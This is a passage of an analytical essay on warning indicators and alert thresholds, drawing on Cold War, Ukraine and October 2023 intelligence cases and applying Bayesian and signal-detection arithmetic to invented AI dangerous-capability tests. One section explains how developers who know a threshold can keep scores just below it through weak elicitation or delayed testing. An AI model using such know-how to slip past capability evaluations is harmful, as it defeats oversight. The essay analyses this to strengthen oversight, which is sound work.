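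It isn't clear what else would have happened at 40. The report mentions the Soviet Union launching a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below the threshold, but censors removed the words just before this, so readers can't tell who made the claim or how firmly. The board found no apparent link between the model and Soviet military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had drawn up contingency plans based on the model's results.

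The other part of RYAN was a list of indicators for officers abroad to check. Andropov gave a KGB institute until November 1981 to produce the first requirements. Its staff asked for more time, and some officers in the field thought the results were badly conceived. By the mid-1980s the list had 292 indicators. An East German copy of the KGB's *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984) groups them into political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic activity. Officers were supposed to watch the White House car park, American blood banks and the treatment of important documents at the US National Archives. Moscow also wanted to know about movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

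In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, Jones thinks that the full catalogue of indicators in the East German records makes RYAN look more rational than earlier excerpts did. For example, Soviet observers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, considers the whole approach out of date because a third of America's strategic nuclear forces were permanently on alert and did not need weeks of visible preparation. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, described how the Warsaw Pact itself would prepare for war.

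Fischer also found no sign that the KGB or the East Germans had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would add up to a warning. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, but he could not tell whether those 226 had pointed towards war or away from it. RYAN had a threshold for the balance of power but, as far as the surviving documents show, none for the signs of an attack.

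From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even when they had nothing new. In principle, this could have supplied the true negative indications that Grabo wanted. But the London station sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters, even though none of its political officers working on RYAN believed an attack was imminent and two of them told their chief so. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, described a vicious circle in which headquarters asked for alarming information, became alarmed when it arrived, and asked for more.

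The most dangerous moment may have come between 7 and 11 November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. That year the planners tried new communications procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads. Jones points out that the RYAN catalogue includes several things that happened during that autumn's exercises, such as large troop airlifts and changes in communications. But the catalogue dates from 1984, so the match doesn't prove that officers were checking those items at the time.

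The Soviet reaction was unusual. Moscow asked its stations in Western Europe about an increased alert at American bases. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and the Soviets flew over 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier years. The American officers running the exercise saw that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert, but did not respond. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the officers had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what such changes might mean.

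It is harder to establish how frightened the Soviet leaders were. In a study for the CIA (1997), Fischer concluded that the fear was probably genuine rather than just propaganda, and documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff. But Fischer later argued for a more balanced view. In 1981 Andropov had privately told East Germany's security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. In May 1983 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. This evidence does not show that the list nearly started a war. More probably, the leaders were already afraid, and RYAN kept supplying them with reports that seemed to justify their fear.

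In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East German spy chief Markus Wolf that the indicators needed to be revised and made more precise, and he worried about being deceived by them. Wolf wrote that someone had to keep assessing whether events really amounted to a crisis. The operation expanded anyway. The KGB created 300 posts for it, and monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack continued until April 1989, well after relations with Washington had improved.

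### American analysts and the Soviet war scare

The Americans also had to interpret Soviet behaviour in the 1980s. Submarine crews were cutting the time they needed to launch their missiles. The army had stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. This time, the Soviets seem to have been preparing to be attacked.

The signs began to appear early in the decade, but American intelligence did not produce its first estimate of them until May 1984. Analysts concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed the leaders' statements to the contrary as propaganda. In June the national intelligence officer for warning summarised much of the opposing evidence in a memorandum that went to President Ronald Reagan. A second estimate in August repeated the conclusion in almost the same words. The board found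 that the analysts had defended a strong interpretation by explaining away the facts that did not fit.

It recommended that analysts set out every major interpretation and give each one two weights: how likely it was to be true, and how much harm would follow if the country wrongly rejected it. Analysts in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation, but under this method they would still have had to tell the president that the less likely one was far more dangerous to ignore.

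### Ukraine, 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then announced that the troops were returning to their bases. It began massing troops again that autumn. By February 2022 it had about 150,000 there, along with field hospitals and supplies of blood. Western governments could all see the build-up, and commercial satellite companies were publishing pictures of it. But the allies had not agreed on a level of build-up at which they had to treat an invasion as probable.

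American officials concluded that Russia was planning a full invasion. In November 2021 they set up a team to plan the response, and they shared intelligence with allies and made some of it public. On 18 February 2022 President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. The French and German governments remained doubtful. France's chief of the defence staff said afterwards that his country's intelligence services had expected Russia to choose another course because the cost of conquering Ukraine would be so high. Anyone who already believed that Russia used troop movements to intimidate its neighbours could explain most of the build-up that way.

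President Volodymyr Zelensky played down the danger in public because he was worried about panic and damage to the economy. Ukraine called up reservists two days before Russia invaded on 24 February and ordered general mobilisation only after the invasion had begun. The Americans were right about the attack but badly underestimated how well Ukraine would fight.

More indicators would probably not have persuaded the French and German governments, because they already knew about the troops. To address the disagreement itself, Ikani recommends that NATO hold regular drills in handling divergent assessments, prepare contingency packages in advance, and make more use of red teams, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. With a package ready, governments could agree on precautions even if they disagreed about whether war was coming.

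### Hamas's attack, October 2023

Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for a mass raid from Gaza more than a year before the October 2023 attack, but officers considered it beyond Hamas's ability. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, and a more senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The prevailing belief was that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted quiet and economic concessions.

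During the night of 6 October, Hamas operatives activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Intelligence officers noticed this and other unusual activity. But operatives had activated such cards before without attacking, and the activity could also have meant that Hamas was holding an exercise or preparing for an Israeli strike.

The Israeli military's inquiries, published in February 2025, describe several consultations that night, including one with the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, a few hours before the attack. The officers did not expect an imminent invasion and were reluctant to take visible steps that might expose their sources. They asked for more information and planned to talk again in the morning. Hamas attacked at 6:29 a.m. Its fighters and others from Gaza killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The military concluded that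 it had failed to protect civilians.

### Failures to notice and failures of review

Most of these failures happened after somebody had noticed the signs.

| Who was judging | Did they notice the signs? | Did they hold a review? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1968 | Yes | Yes, weekly | The president read the last sign differently |
| Israel, 1973 | Yes | Yes, twice in the last four days | Reviewers relied on the Concept |
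| Soviet Union, RYAN | They reported signs of a plan that did not exist | Yes, repeatedly | Officers supplied what headquarters expected |
| United States, Soviet war scare | Partly | Yes, but only in 1984 | Slow start, then a conclusion that analysts would not reopen |
| France and Germany, 2022 | Yes | Yes | They thought an invasion too costly for Russia |
| Israel, 2023 | Yes, though officers had dismissed the plan | Yes, overnight | They waited for clearer evidence |

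The American handling of the war scare is the best example of a delay that a fixed trigger could have shortened. American agencies ran double agents who knew what Soviet-bloc services were asking their spies to find, but nobody connected this information with the warning system's list of key indicators. If the list had included "Soviet intelligence orders its stations to look for signs of an American first strike", with a review due within a month, analysts would probably have had to assess the evidence in 1982 or 1983. They might still have called the war scare propaganda, but they would have had time to reconsider before Able Archer.

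In Israel in 2023, a trigger could have worked even earlier. When Hamas rehearsed a plan that Israel already had, a rule could have sent the analyst's warning to people outside the chain of command that had dismissed the plan. On the night of the attack, another review would have helped little because the officers were already holding one. They needed a tripwire that set off a modest, discreet response, such as waking the garrisons and manning positions inside the bases. That would have partly addressed their concern about exposing sources, but it would also have woken troops unnecessarily on the earlier occasions when the SIM cards were a false alarm.

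A review trigger would not have helped Israel in 1973, because the same people would have examined the same evidence with the same assumption. A tripwire that automatically called up reserves when the Soviet families left might have gained Israel about a day. But its leaders would have had to accept such a rule a few months after an expensive alert that ended without a war, and they would have been strongly tempted to make an exception.

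In 1968, a trigger could not have revealed a Soviet decision to invade Czechoslovakia before the Politburo made one, or given NATO governments a response they were willing to use. A trigger also could not have settled the argument over Ukraine, because the allies disagreed about Putin's reasoning, not the number of troops he had.

RYAN is the main argument against making the response automatic. The Soviet score was only five points above the critical threshold, on a scale that rested on an untested assumption. A false alarm that wakes a garrison does little harm, but one that led to a pre-emptive nuclear strike could have killed millions of people. A tripwire is easier to justify when people can reverse the action it triggers and the other side is unlikely to mistake that action for an attack.

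### What the case studies leave out

People usually study warning after it has failed. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, draws on more than two dozen cases between 1939 and 2010, all of them surprises. It identifies recurring barriers to warning, including pressure for consensus, fixed assumptions and fear of raising false alarms. These barriers may be just as common in offices that give good warnings, and studying only surprises can't show whether they are. The five cases here have the same weakness, since each is famous for something that went wrong or nearly did.

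Grabo reports that analysts using indicators correctly forecast both North Korea's attack in 1950 and China's intervention later that year, although hardly anyone believed them. These successes need the same caution, because how impressive they are depends on how often analysts using the same method predicted attacks that never came.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. Once people know the outcome, they can pick out the reports that pointed to it and forget the others that analysts had at the time. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board admitted that some of its confidence came from information that analysts did not have in 1984. It also chose to treat odd Soviet actions as a pattern, though it accepted that some of them could have harmless explanations individually. Its criticism of the 1984 estimates may well be right, but the board had an easier job than the analysts who wrote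 them.

In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) try to make such judgements fairer. They would first establish who was surprised, in what way and when, and only then ask whether the surprise was justified. They would treat excusable mistakes differently from negligent ones. This helps assign blame, but it can't show how well an indicator works, because that requires counting the times when the indicator was present and nothing happened.

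Some of those times appear in these cases. Egypt had held its autumn exercises for years before 1973, Russia had massed troops in the spring of 2021, and Hamas had activated SIM cards before. No attack followed on those occasions, yet the same activities later became part of the evidence that an attack should have been foreseeable. Historians rarely have a full record of such quiet periods.

Schaefer and colleagues publish monthly Soviet summaries from RYAN, dated August 1986 to April 1989, in which intelligence officers listed possible signs of a surprise nuclear attack. The Cold War was ending and no attack was coming, so a researcher could go through the summaries and count how many indicators seemed to be present anyway.

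## The mathematics of setting a threshold

Counting how often an indicator appears in quiet periods gives its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alert. To work out how likely danger is after an alert, people also need the hit rate, the share of dangerous cases that raise an alert, and the prior, the probability of danger before considering the evidence.

### The chance of danger after an alert

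Suppose that 1% of new AI models can do something dangerous, and that a test raises an alert for 90% of those models and for 5% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The test catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless models. That makes 585 alerts, about 15% of which are real.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

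P(danger | alert) = (prior × hit rate) ÷ [(prior × hit rate) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

= (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ [(0.01 × 0.90) + (0.99 × 0.05)] ≈ 0.15

The test is still informative. An alert raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 1% to 15%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 0.1%, since only ten of the 9,415 models that don't trigger one are dangerous. Most alerts are false because harmless models are so common, and better tests only partly solve this. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) gives the example of a workplace drug test with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If 2% of employees use drugs, only 28% of those who test positive are users.

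It's easy to mistake the 90% for the 15%, an error called the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) applies the idea to ecology, where researchers look for statistical patterns that precede a sudden collapse. Simulated systems that drift by chance can produce the same patterns as systems approaching a tipping point. So even if a pattern came before every known collapse, seeing it again might be only weak evidence that another collapse is coming.

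Rarity also makes it misleading to score a warning system by how often it is right. In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and he reputedly said, "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." If he gave one answer a year, he was right about 96% of the time without ever warning of war.

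### Moving the threshold

A test usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alert. A lower threshold flags more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. People tend to confuse how well a test distinguishes danger from noise with where its users have set the threshold, and McClelland recommends separating the two.

One measure of the first is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Suppose that the scores of dangerous models form a bell curve, and that the scores of harmless models form another of the same width. Then d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the test above, that is 1.282 − (−1.645), or about 2.93. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged but alters everything else:

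| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses per 10,000 models | False alarms per 10,000 models | Chance of danger after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73% | 1% | 27 | 99 | 42% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Low | 98% | 20% | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |

Which row is best depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. People who don't decide this may be swayed by recent events. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, another American warship in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders more willing to fire. Two incidents can't prove this, but experiments show that people shift their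 thresholds when the consequences of the two errors change.

### What acting costs

An action is worth taking when the chance of danger multiplied by the loss it would avert exceeds what it costs:

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

Suppose that the loss L is 100, in whatever unit. After an alert with a 15% chance of danger, the expected loss is about 15. A review that costs 1 is worth holding, but halting work on the model at a cost of 30 is not. The review breaks even at a probability of 1% and the halt at 30%, so the threshold for a review should be lower. Applying these costs to the same 10,000 models gives the following totals, including 100 for every miss:

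| Threshold | Total cost if every alert starts a review | Total cost if every alert starts a halt |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2,900 | 7,900 |
| Middle | 1,600 | 18,600 |
| Low | 2,300 | 62,500 |

Never responding would result in a loss of 10,000. Of the three thresholds, the middle one gives the lowest loss for reviews and the high one gives the lowest loss for halts. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) notes, in a discussion of climate tipping points, that if an action has no downside, people should take it without waiting for a warning. Writing about strategic warning in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, Chan (1979) made the general point that accuracy alone can't determine how good a forecast is, because its value depends on the policy it serves.

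Doctors reason in much the same way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before they start chemotherapy.

For AI, the loss L is the most uncertain number, because nobody knows how much harm a dangerous model would do. At a 15% chance of danger, the review is worthwhile if L is above 6.5, and the halt only if L is above 195. Two people who estimate L at 20 and 150 disagree widely about the harm, but both should support the review and oppose the halt.

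This calculation overstates the value of a review, however, because it assumes that holding one averts the loss, when a review can do so only if it leads to some action. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to influence what the doctor does. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer therefore worked with two thresholds, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out. Testing makes sense between the two. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test.

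Suppose, then, that reviewers correctly confirm 90% of real dangers, wrongly find danger in 10% of harmless models, and order a halt whenever they find it. With a chance of danger p, the expected costs are:

- 100p for doing nothing;
- 30 for an immediate halt;
- 1 + 30 × [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)] + 100 × 0.1p, or 4 + 34p, for a review.

Reviewing has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 6% and 76%. Starting a fallible review therefore takes stronger evidence than it would under the simple rule, but still much weaker evidence than a halt. At the middle threshold in the table, reviewing all 585 alerts would cost about 5,400 in reviews, halts and remaining losses, compared with 9,000 for ignoring them and 17,550 for halting at every one. These figures hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the test's mistakes. If reviewers only rerun the original test, they will mostly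 confirm its errors.

### Lead time

A threshold also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the invented AI company described earlier, which measures how long a hacking task its models can finish alone, decides that real danger begins at a time horizon of forty hours. Its review threshold is also forty hours, so it has no lead time.

The review and better security take 125 days, and elicitation adds three weeks. If the company tests every fourteen weeks, a model could also cross the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. In total, the company needs 244 days, or about eight months.

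Let D be the level at which danger lies, d the number of months in which the horizon doubles, and T the number of months that testing, review and safeguards take together. Over T months the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). To reach D no sooner than T months after crossing the threshold X, it must satisfy X × 2^(T/d) = D, so:

X = D ÷ 2^(T/d)

The result depends heavily on d when D is forty hours and T is eight months. The three values of d below are within the range researchers have measured for AI models.

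| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Threshold | Threshold with a twofold safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 18 hours | 9 hours |
| 4 months | 4 times | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 2.9 months | 6.8 times | 6 hours | 3 hours |

If the company underestimates the speed of progress, its safeguards will be ready too late. Suppose it assumes a doubling time of seven months and therefore sets its threshold at eighteen hours, but the true doubling time is four months. Models will reach forty hours about four and a half months after crossing that threshold, and seventy-two hours by the time the safeguards are ready.

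Rearranging the formula gives a lead time of d × log₂(D ÷ X), so halving the doubling time halves the lead time. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports a similar pattern in experiments on a heated device that can start producing self-sustaining sound waves. The warning time shrank as conditions changed faster, whatever threshold the experimenters used for the warning signal.

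The company could also shorten T by preparing its safeguards in advance. If the doubling time is four months, cutting T from eight months to four would let the company raise the threshold from ten hours to twenty, and fewer harmless models would then trigger a review.

The safety margin in the last column allows for measurement error. If a test is as likely to read low as high, a threshold of ten hours will miss half the models with a true horizon of ten hours. Suppose that an error of one standard deviation doubles or halves the measured horizon. A threshold of five hours would then catch about 84% of the ten-hour models. To catch 95%, the company would have to divide ten hours by about 3.1, which puts the threshold at 3.2 hours.

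Earthquake warning has an error of about this size. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) simulated ten million earthquakes and assumed a warning system that immediately had the size and location of each one. Even then, the shaking at a given place typically differed from the forecast by a factor of two. When the system sent alerts only for forecast shaking above a damage level of 20% of the force of gravity, 63% of the outcomes were missed alerts and 25% were correct alerts, excluding earthquakes for which it correctly sent no alert. Small or distant earthquakes vastly outnumber the strongest ones, so the few of them that shake harder than forecast make up most of the misses. The same could happen with AI if many models score just below a threshold.

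A margin of this kind doesn't correct a test that consistently underestimates capability, and repeating the test and averaging the results would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how testing for dangerous capabilities might fail. As AI systems become more capable, testers who don't improve their methods risk increasingly biased estimates and longer delays in noticing that a model has crossed a threshold.

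A fixed threshold can also go out of date. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) tested warnings on a simulated system under rapid change and found that the best threshold moved over time. An indicator designed for rapid change did almost as well with a fixed threshold as with the best one at each moment. An AI company could try something similar by triggering a review when it projects that models will reach a forty-hour horizon within eight months. The rule would stay the same, but faster progress would trigger the review at a shorter current horizon. However, the company would have more room to argue about the projection.

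### Signs that share a cause

People often feel surer when several indicators appear together. How much surer they should be depends on whether the indicators are independent.

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing it if there is danger divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. Suppose each of three signs appears for 30% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a ratio of 3. If the signs are independent within each group, all three appear for 2.7% of dangerous models (0.3³) and 0.1% of harmless ones (0.1³), so the combined ratio is 27. A 1% prior probability of danger means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 27 gives odds of 27 to 99, or a probability of about 21%.

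Now suppose all three signs have the same cause. They might be hacking tests built from the same published exercises, which some models saw in training. Whenever one sign appears, the others do too, so all three appear for 30% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. The ratio is still 3, so the odds are 3 to 99 and the probability that the model is dangerous is about 3%. With the fallible reviewers described above, that is too low to justify a review, though 21% would be enough.

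Most real indicators lie somewhere between these extremes. To find out where, the company would need to check how often the signs appear together in harmless models, because a shared innocent cause would show up there. A threshold such as "any three of these ten indicators" does not account for shared causes, so a single large military exercise, Grabo's example, would meet it. It would be safer to group indicators that could share a cause and count each group only once.

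The same reasoning applies when no indicator crosses its threshold. If three tests would all miss a capability for the same reason, such as weak elicitation, three negative results are hardly more reassuring than one.

### Betts's argument that failure is inevitable

Betts argued that reorganising intelligence services cannot prevent failures, because evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge their judgements, and reforms decay. He blamed most of the major failures on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He thought the usual remedies were either impractical or created new problems while solving old ones. One of these remedies is worst-case analysis, which amounts to setting a very low threshold. According to an essay on the website E-IR that summarises his argument, when analysts treat every threat as genuine, all threats come to look equal and people become less sensitive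 to the real ones. False alarms can also discredit the person who raised them, as Elazar found in Israel in 1973.

There is some evidence of this effect outside intelligence. Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes research finding that frequent false alarms significantly increase deaths and injuries from tornadoes. After one of the worst tornadoes of 2011 struck Joplin, Missouri, the US National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. Almost 80% of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false at the time. At the middle threshold in the AI example, the figure would be 85%.

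Part of Betts's conclusion, that some failures are inevitable, follows from arithmetic. As long as some harmless models score higher than some dangerous ones, no threshold can eliminate both misses and false alarms. But this doesn't determine how many failures there will be, and Betts accepted that modest reforms might make errors less likely.

His argument is weaker when an alert triggers a cheap review rather than a mobilisation or a siren. Suppose repeated false alarms make the company's reviewers careless, so that they confirm fewer of the real dangers but still order needless halts for 10% of harmless models. With the costs used above, reviewing every alert still costs less than ignoring them all, as long as the reviewers confirm at least about a third of the real dangers. Minson and colleagues reached a similar result for earthquakes. People who could tolerate false alerts did best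 with a trigger far below the level of shaking that causes damage, even though most of their alerts were unnecessary.

A siren also depends on thousands of people believing it, whereas a triggered review needs only a few people, who must carry it out whether or not they believe the alert. But after forty reviews that found nothing, they may rush the next one. One defence is to record whether the reviewers' findings turn out to be right or wrong. McClelland cites Dutch weather forecasters who learned after a year that they had been overforecasting and were markedly more accurate by the end of the next. AI reviewers would get such feedback much more slowly, because dangers are rare and a successful precaution may hide whether there was one. The company could give them some practice by adding unannounced test cases whose answers it already knows.

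Betts's point about leaders is harder to answer, because lowering the threshold only gives a chief executive more findings to ignore.

### When developers know the threshold

The hit rate, treated so far as a fixed property of the test, may change once developers know where the threshold lies. A company that wants to avoid a review could stop training just short of the threshold, put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, or delay a test.

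Suppose that developers keep scores below the threshold for half the dangerous models the test would have caught. The hit rate falls from 90% to 45%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls from 15% to 8%. Misses change more, rising from ten to 55 out of every 100 dangerous models. A model that scores below the threshold is now more than five times as likely to be dangerous, and no one could tell from the test results.

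A threshold may change how even honest developers behave. The University of Augsburg's *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, by Florian Diekert and colleagues, models people who profit from a system, such as a fishery, that could suddenly collapse if they push it too far. Having a warning system makes them more cautious at first. If no warning comes, they reasonably conclude that collapse is unlikely and take more risk, and under some conditions the total risk is higher than it would be without the system. The same could happen at an AI company that treats every score below the threshold as permission to speed up. In the model, though, the people who receive the warning control the danger directly, while an AI company also has to worry about what its rivals do.

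Knowing where the danger begins can also encourage restraint, especially if people know the exact point. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a catastrophe. Compared with earlier work, the results suggest that uncertainty about the danger point may have to fall to between 10% and 30% of that point's value before groups reliably act together. If the danger began at forty hours, they would need to know that point to within about four to twelve hours. Even with an early warning, groups didn't always contribute enough to be safe.

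Keeping the threshold secret would make evasion harder, but then outsiders could not check whether a company had followed its own rule. Publishing the threshold and keeping some of the test tasks secret may be a better compromise. It also helps to choose indicators that a developer cannot avoid, as Patton tried to do when choosing indicators of Soviet preparations for war.

Another option is to review a few quiet models at random. In the example with evasion, a quiet model has only a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, well below the 6% at which a review is worth doing. Random reviews would therefore be worthwhile only if they also discouraged evasion or showed how common it was.

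## Experiments with analysts and the record of triggers in finance, health and nuclear safety

The worked examples above used invented hit rates and false-alarm rates. Researchers can measure real ones by giving people a task with a known answer or by going through a long record of past alerts. Psychologists have run such tests on one technique that intelligence services teach, and economists, health officials and nuclear regulators have records of past alerts.

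### Reviews of structured techniques

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, the United States passed a law in 2004 requiring its intelligence analysts to use structured analytic techniques. These are step-by-step methods that make analysts show their reasoning. Indicator lists are among the most common, along with brainstorming, checks of key assumptions and the analysis of competing hypotheses.

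In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) evaluated twelve core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. Indicator lists were not among the three. A third of the 80 analysts he surveyed at one American agency said they never used the techniques. Those trained in the techniques were more likely to use them, but time pressure made no clear difference.

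Other researchers dispute two of Coulthart's three favourable verdicts. In a 2017 journal article, he called the evidence for the analysis of competing hypotheses highly credible. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami replied in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) that the existing studies were small, often lacked a proper control group and rarely measured accuracy.

The second dispute is about devil's advocacy, in which someone has to argue against the group's view. The RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) cites studies in which this did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident. Coulthart, however, found that conflict tends to improve analysis. Both could be right if conflict helps only when the disagreement is real.

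The RAND team also read 63 American intelligence publications. Eighteen of them used a structured technique, and only three of those included a set of indicators. Artner and colleagues judged that the eighteen considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which mostly assumed that current trends would continue. But the analysts had chosen whether to use a technique, so the wider range may simply reflect more careful analysts or more time. The team did not check whether the forecasts came true, and it presented the exercise as a pilot.

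### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst scores each cell from −2 to +2 for how well the evidence fits the explanation, then adds up only the negative scores and favors the explanation with the fewest points against it.

Ignoring the positive scores can give strange results. Suppose one explanation scores +2 on four pieces of evidence and −2 on a fifth, and a rival scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. The rival wins because its negative scores total −1 and the first explanation's total −2, even though four of the five pieces of evidence favour the first.

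Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly chose half to train in the technique and then use it. The other half used whatever method they liked. Everyone got the same puzzle about a captured man who belonged to one of four invented tribes. It gave each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve traits were in each tribe, and which of them the man had. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

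*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written workings of the same 50 analysts, so the two papers describe one experiment.

| Measure | Used the technique | Used no set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
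| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of all twelve traits | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Conclusion matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Random guesses would have had an average error of 0.33, so both groups did better than chance, but neither did well. The difference in accuracy between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). With only 25 people in each group, the technique could have helped slightly or done noticeable harm. The trained analysts were much better at recognising which traits were informative, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Only five of them followed the technique's central rule of relying on the negative scores alone.

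Real evidence doesn't usually come with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer material. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether people suspected of graffiti were gang members or street artists. The evidence included words such as "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. On several tests, the technique did not make people's judgements more consistent with one another or with the rules of probability. However, the participants were not analysts, and the puzzles had no correct answers, so the study could not measure accuracy.

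Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which users of the technique tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence. They made this mistake more often when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. People reviewing an AI model could make the same mistake with the overlapping hacking tests described earlier, and using a table with a row for each test might make it more likely.

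Simple arithmetic worked better than the technique. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 0.09. Much of the second improvement came from errors cancelling out, since averaging random numbers also reduced the error. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it could not do for random numbers. Most of the reduction in error came from combining the answers of two or three people. A review panel of three could easily do this by having each member write down a probability before they discuss the case.

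### Indicator lists remain untested

No published experiment appears to compare analysts who use an indicator list with analysts who rely on unaided judgement. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique corrects the errors it is meant to. Ramsey and Boerner's experiment at the National Indications Center measured whether five judges agreed about indicators, but not whether the indicators improved warnings.

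The tribes experiment came closest, because the last step of the technique is to name future developments that would support or undermine the conclusion. Eighteen of the 25 trained analysts did this, producing 68 indicators in total. Dhami and colleagues judged that 22 could confirm the analyst's conclusion, 19 could count against it, and 27 (about 40%) could do either, depending on the circumstances. Those 27 would have been of little use to the analyst without further information. Anyone drafting a list for AI could sort the proposed indicators in the same way and rewrite the ambiguous ones, though this would not show that the remaining ones work.

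A proper test would give two groups the same reports from disguised historical cases, including many in which nothing happened, and give only one group an indicator list. Researchers could compare the groups' misses, false alarms and lead time. A third group could have the list and a rule requiring a written review when an indicator reaches a set threshold, which would separate the effect of the list from that of the rule.

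### Signals before a currency crisis

Economists have far more past events to learn from. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart counted 76 crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. They combined falls in a country's currency and foreign reserves into one index, and defined a crisis as a month when the index was more than three standard deviations above that country's average. This stopped them from deciding afterwards what counted as a crisis.

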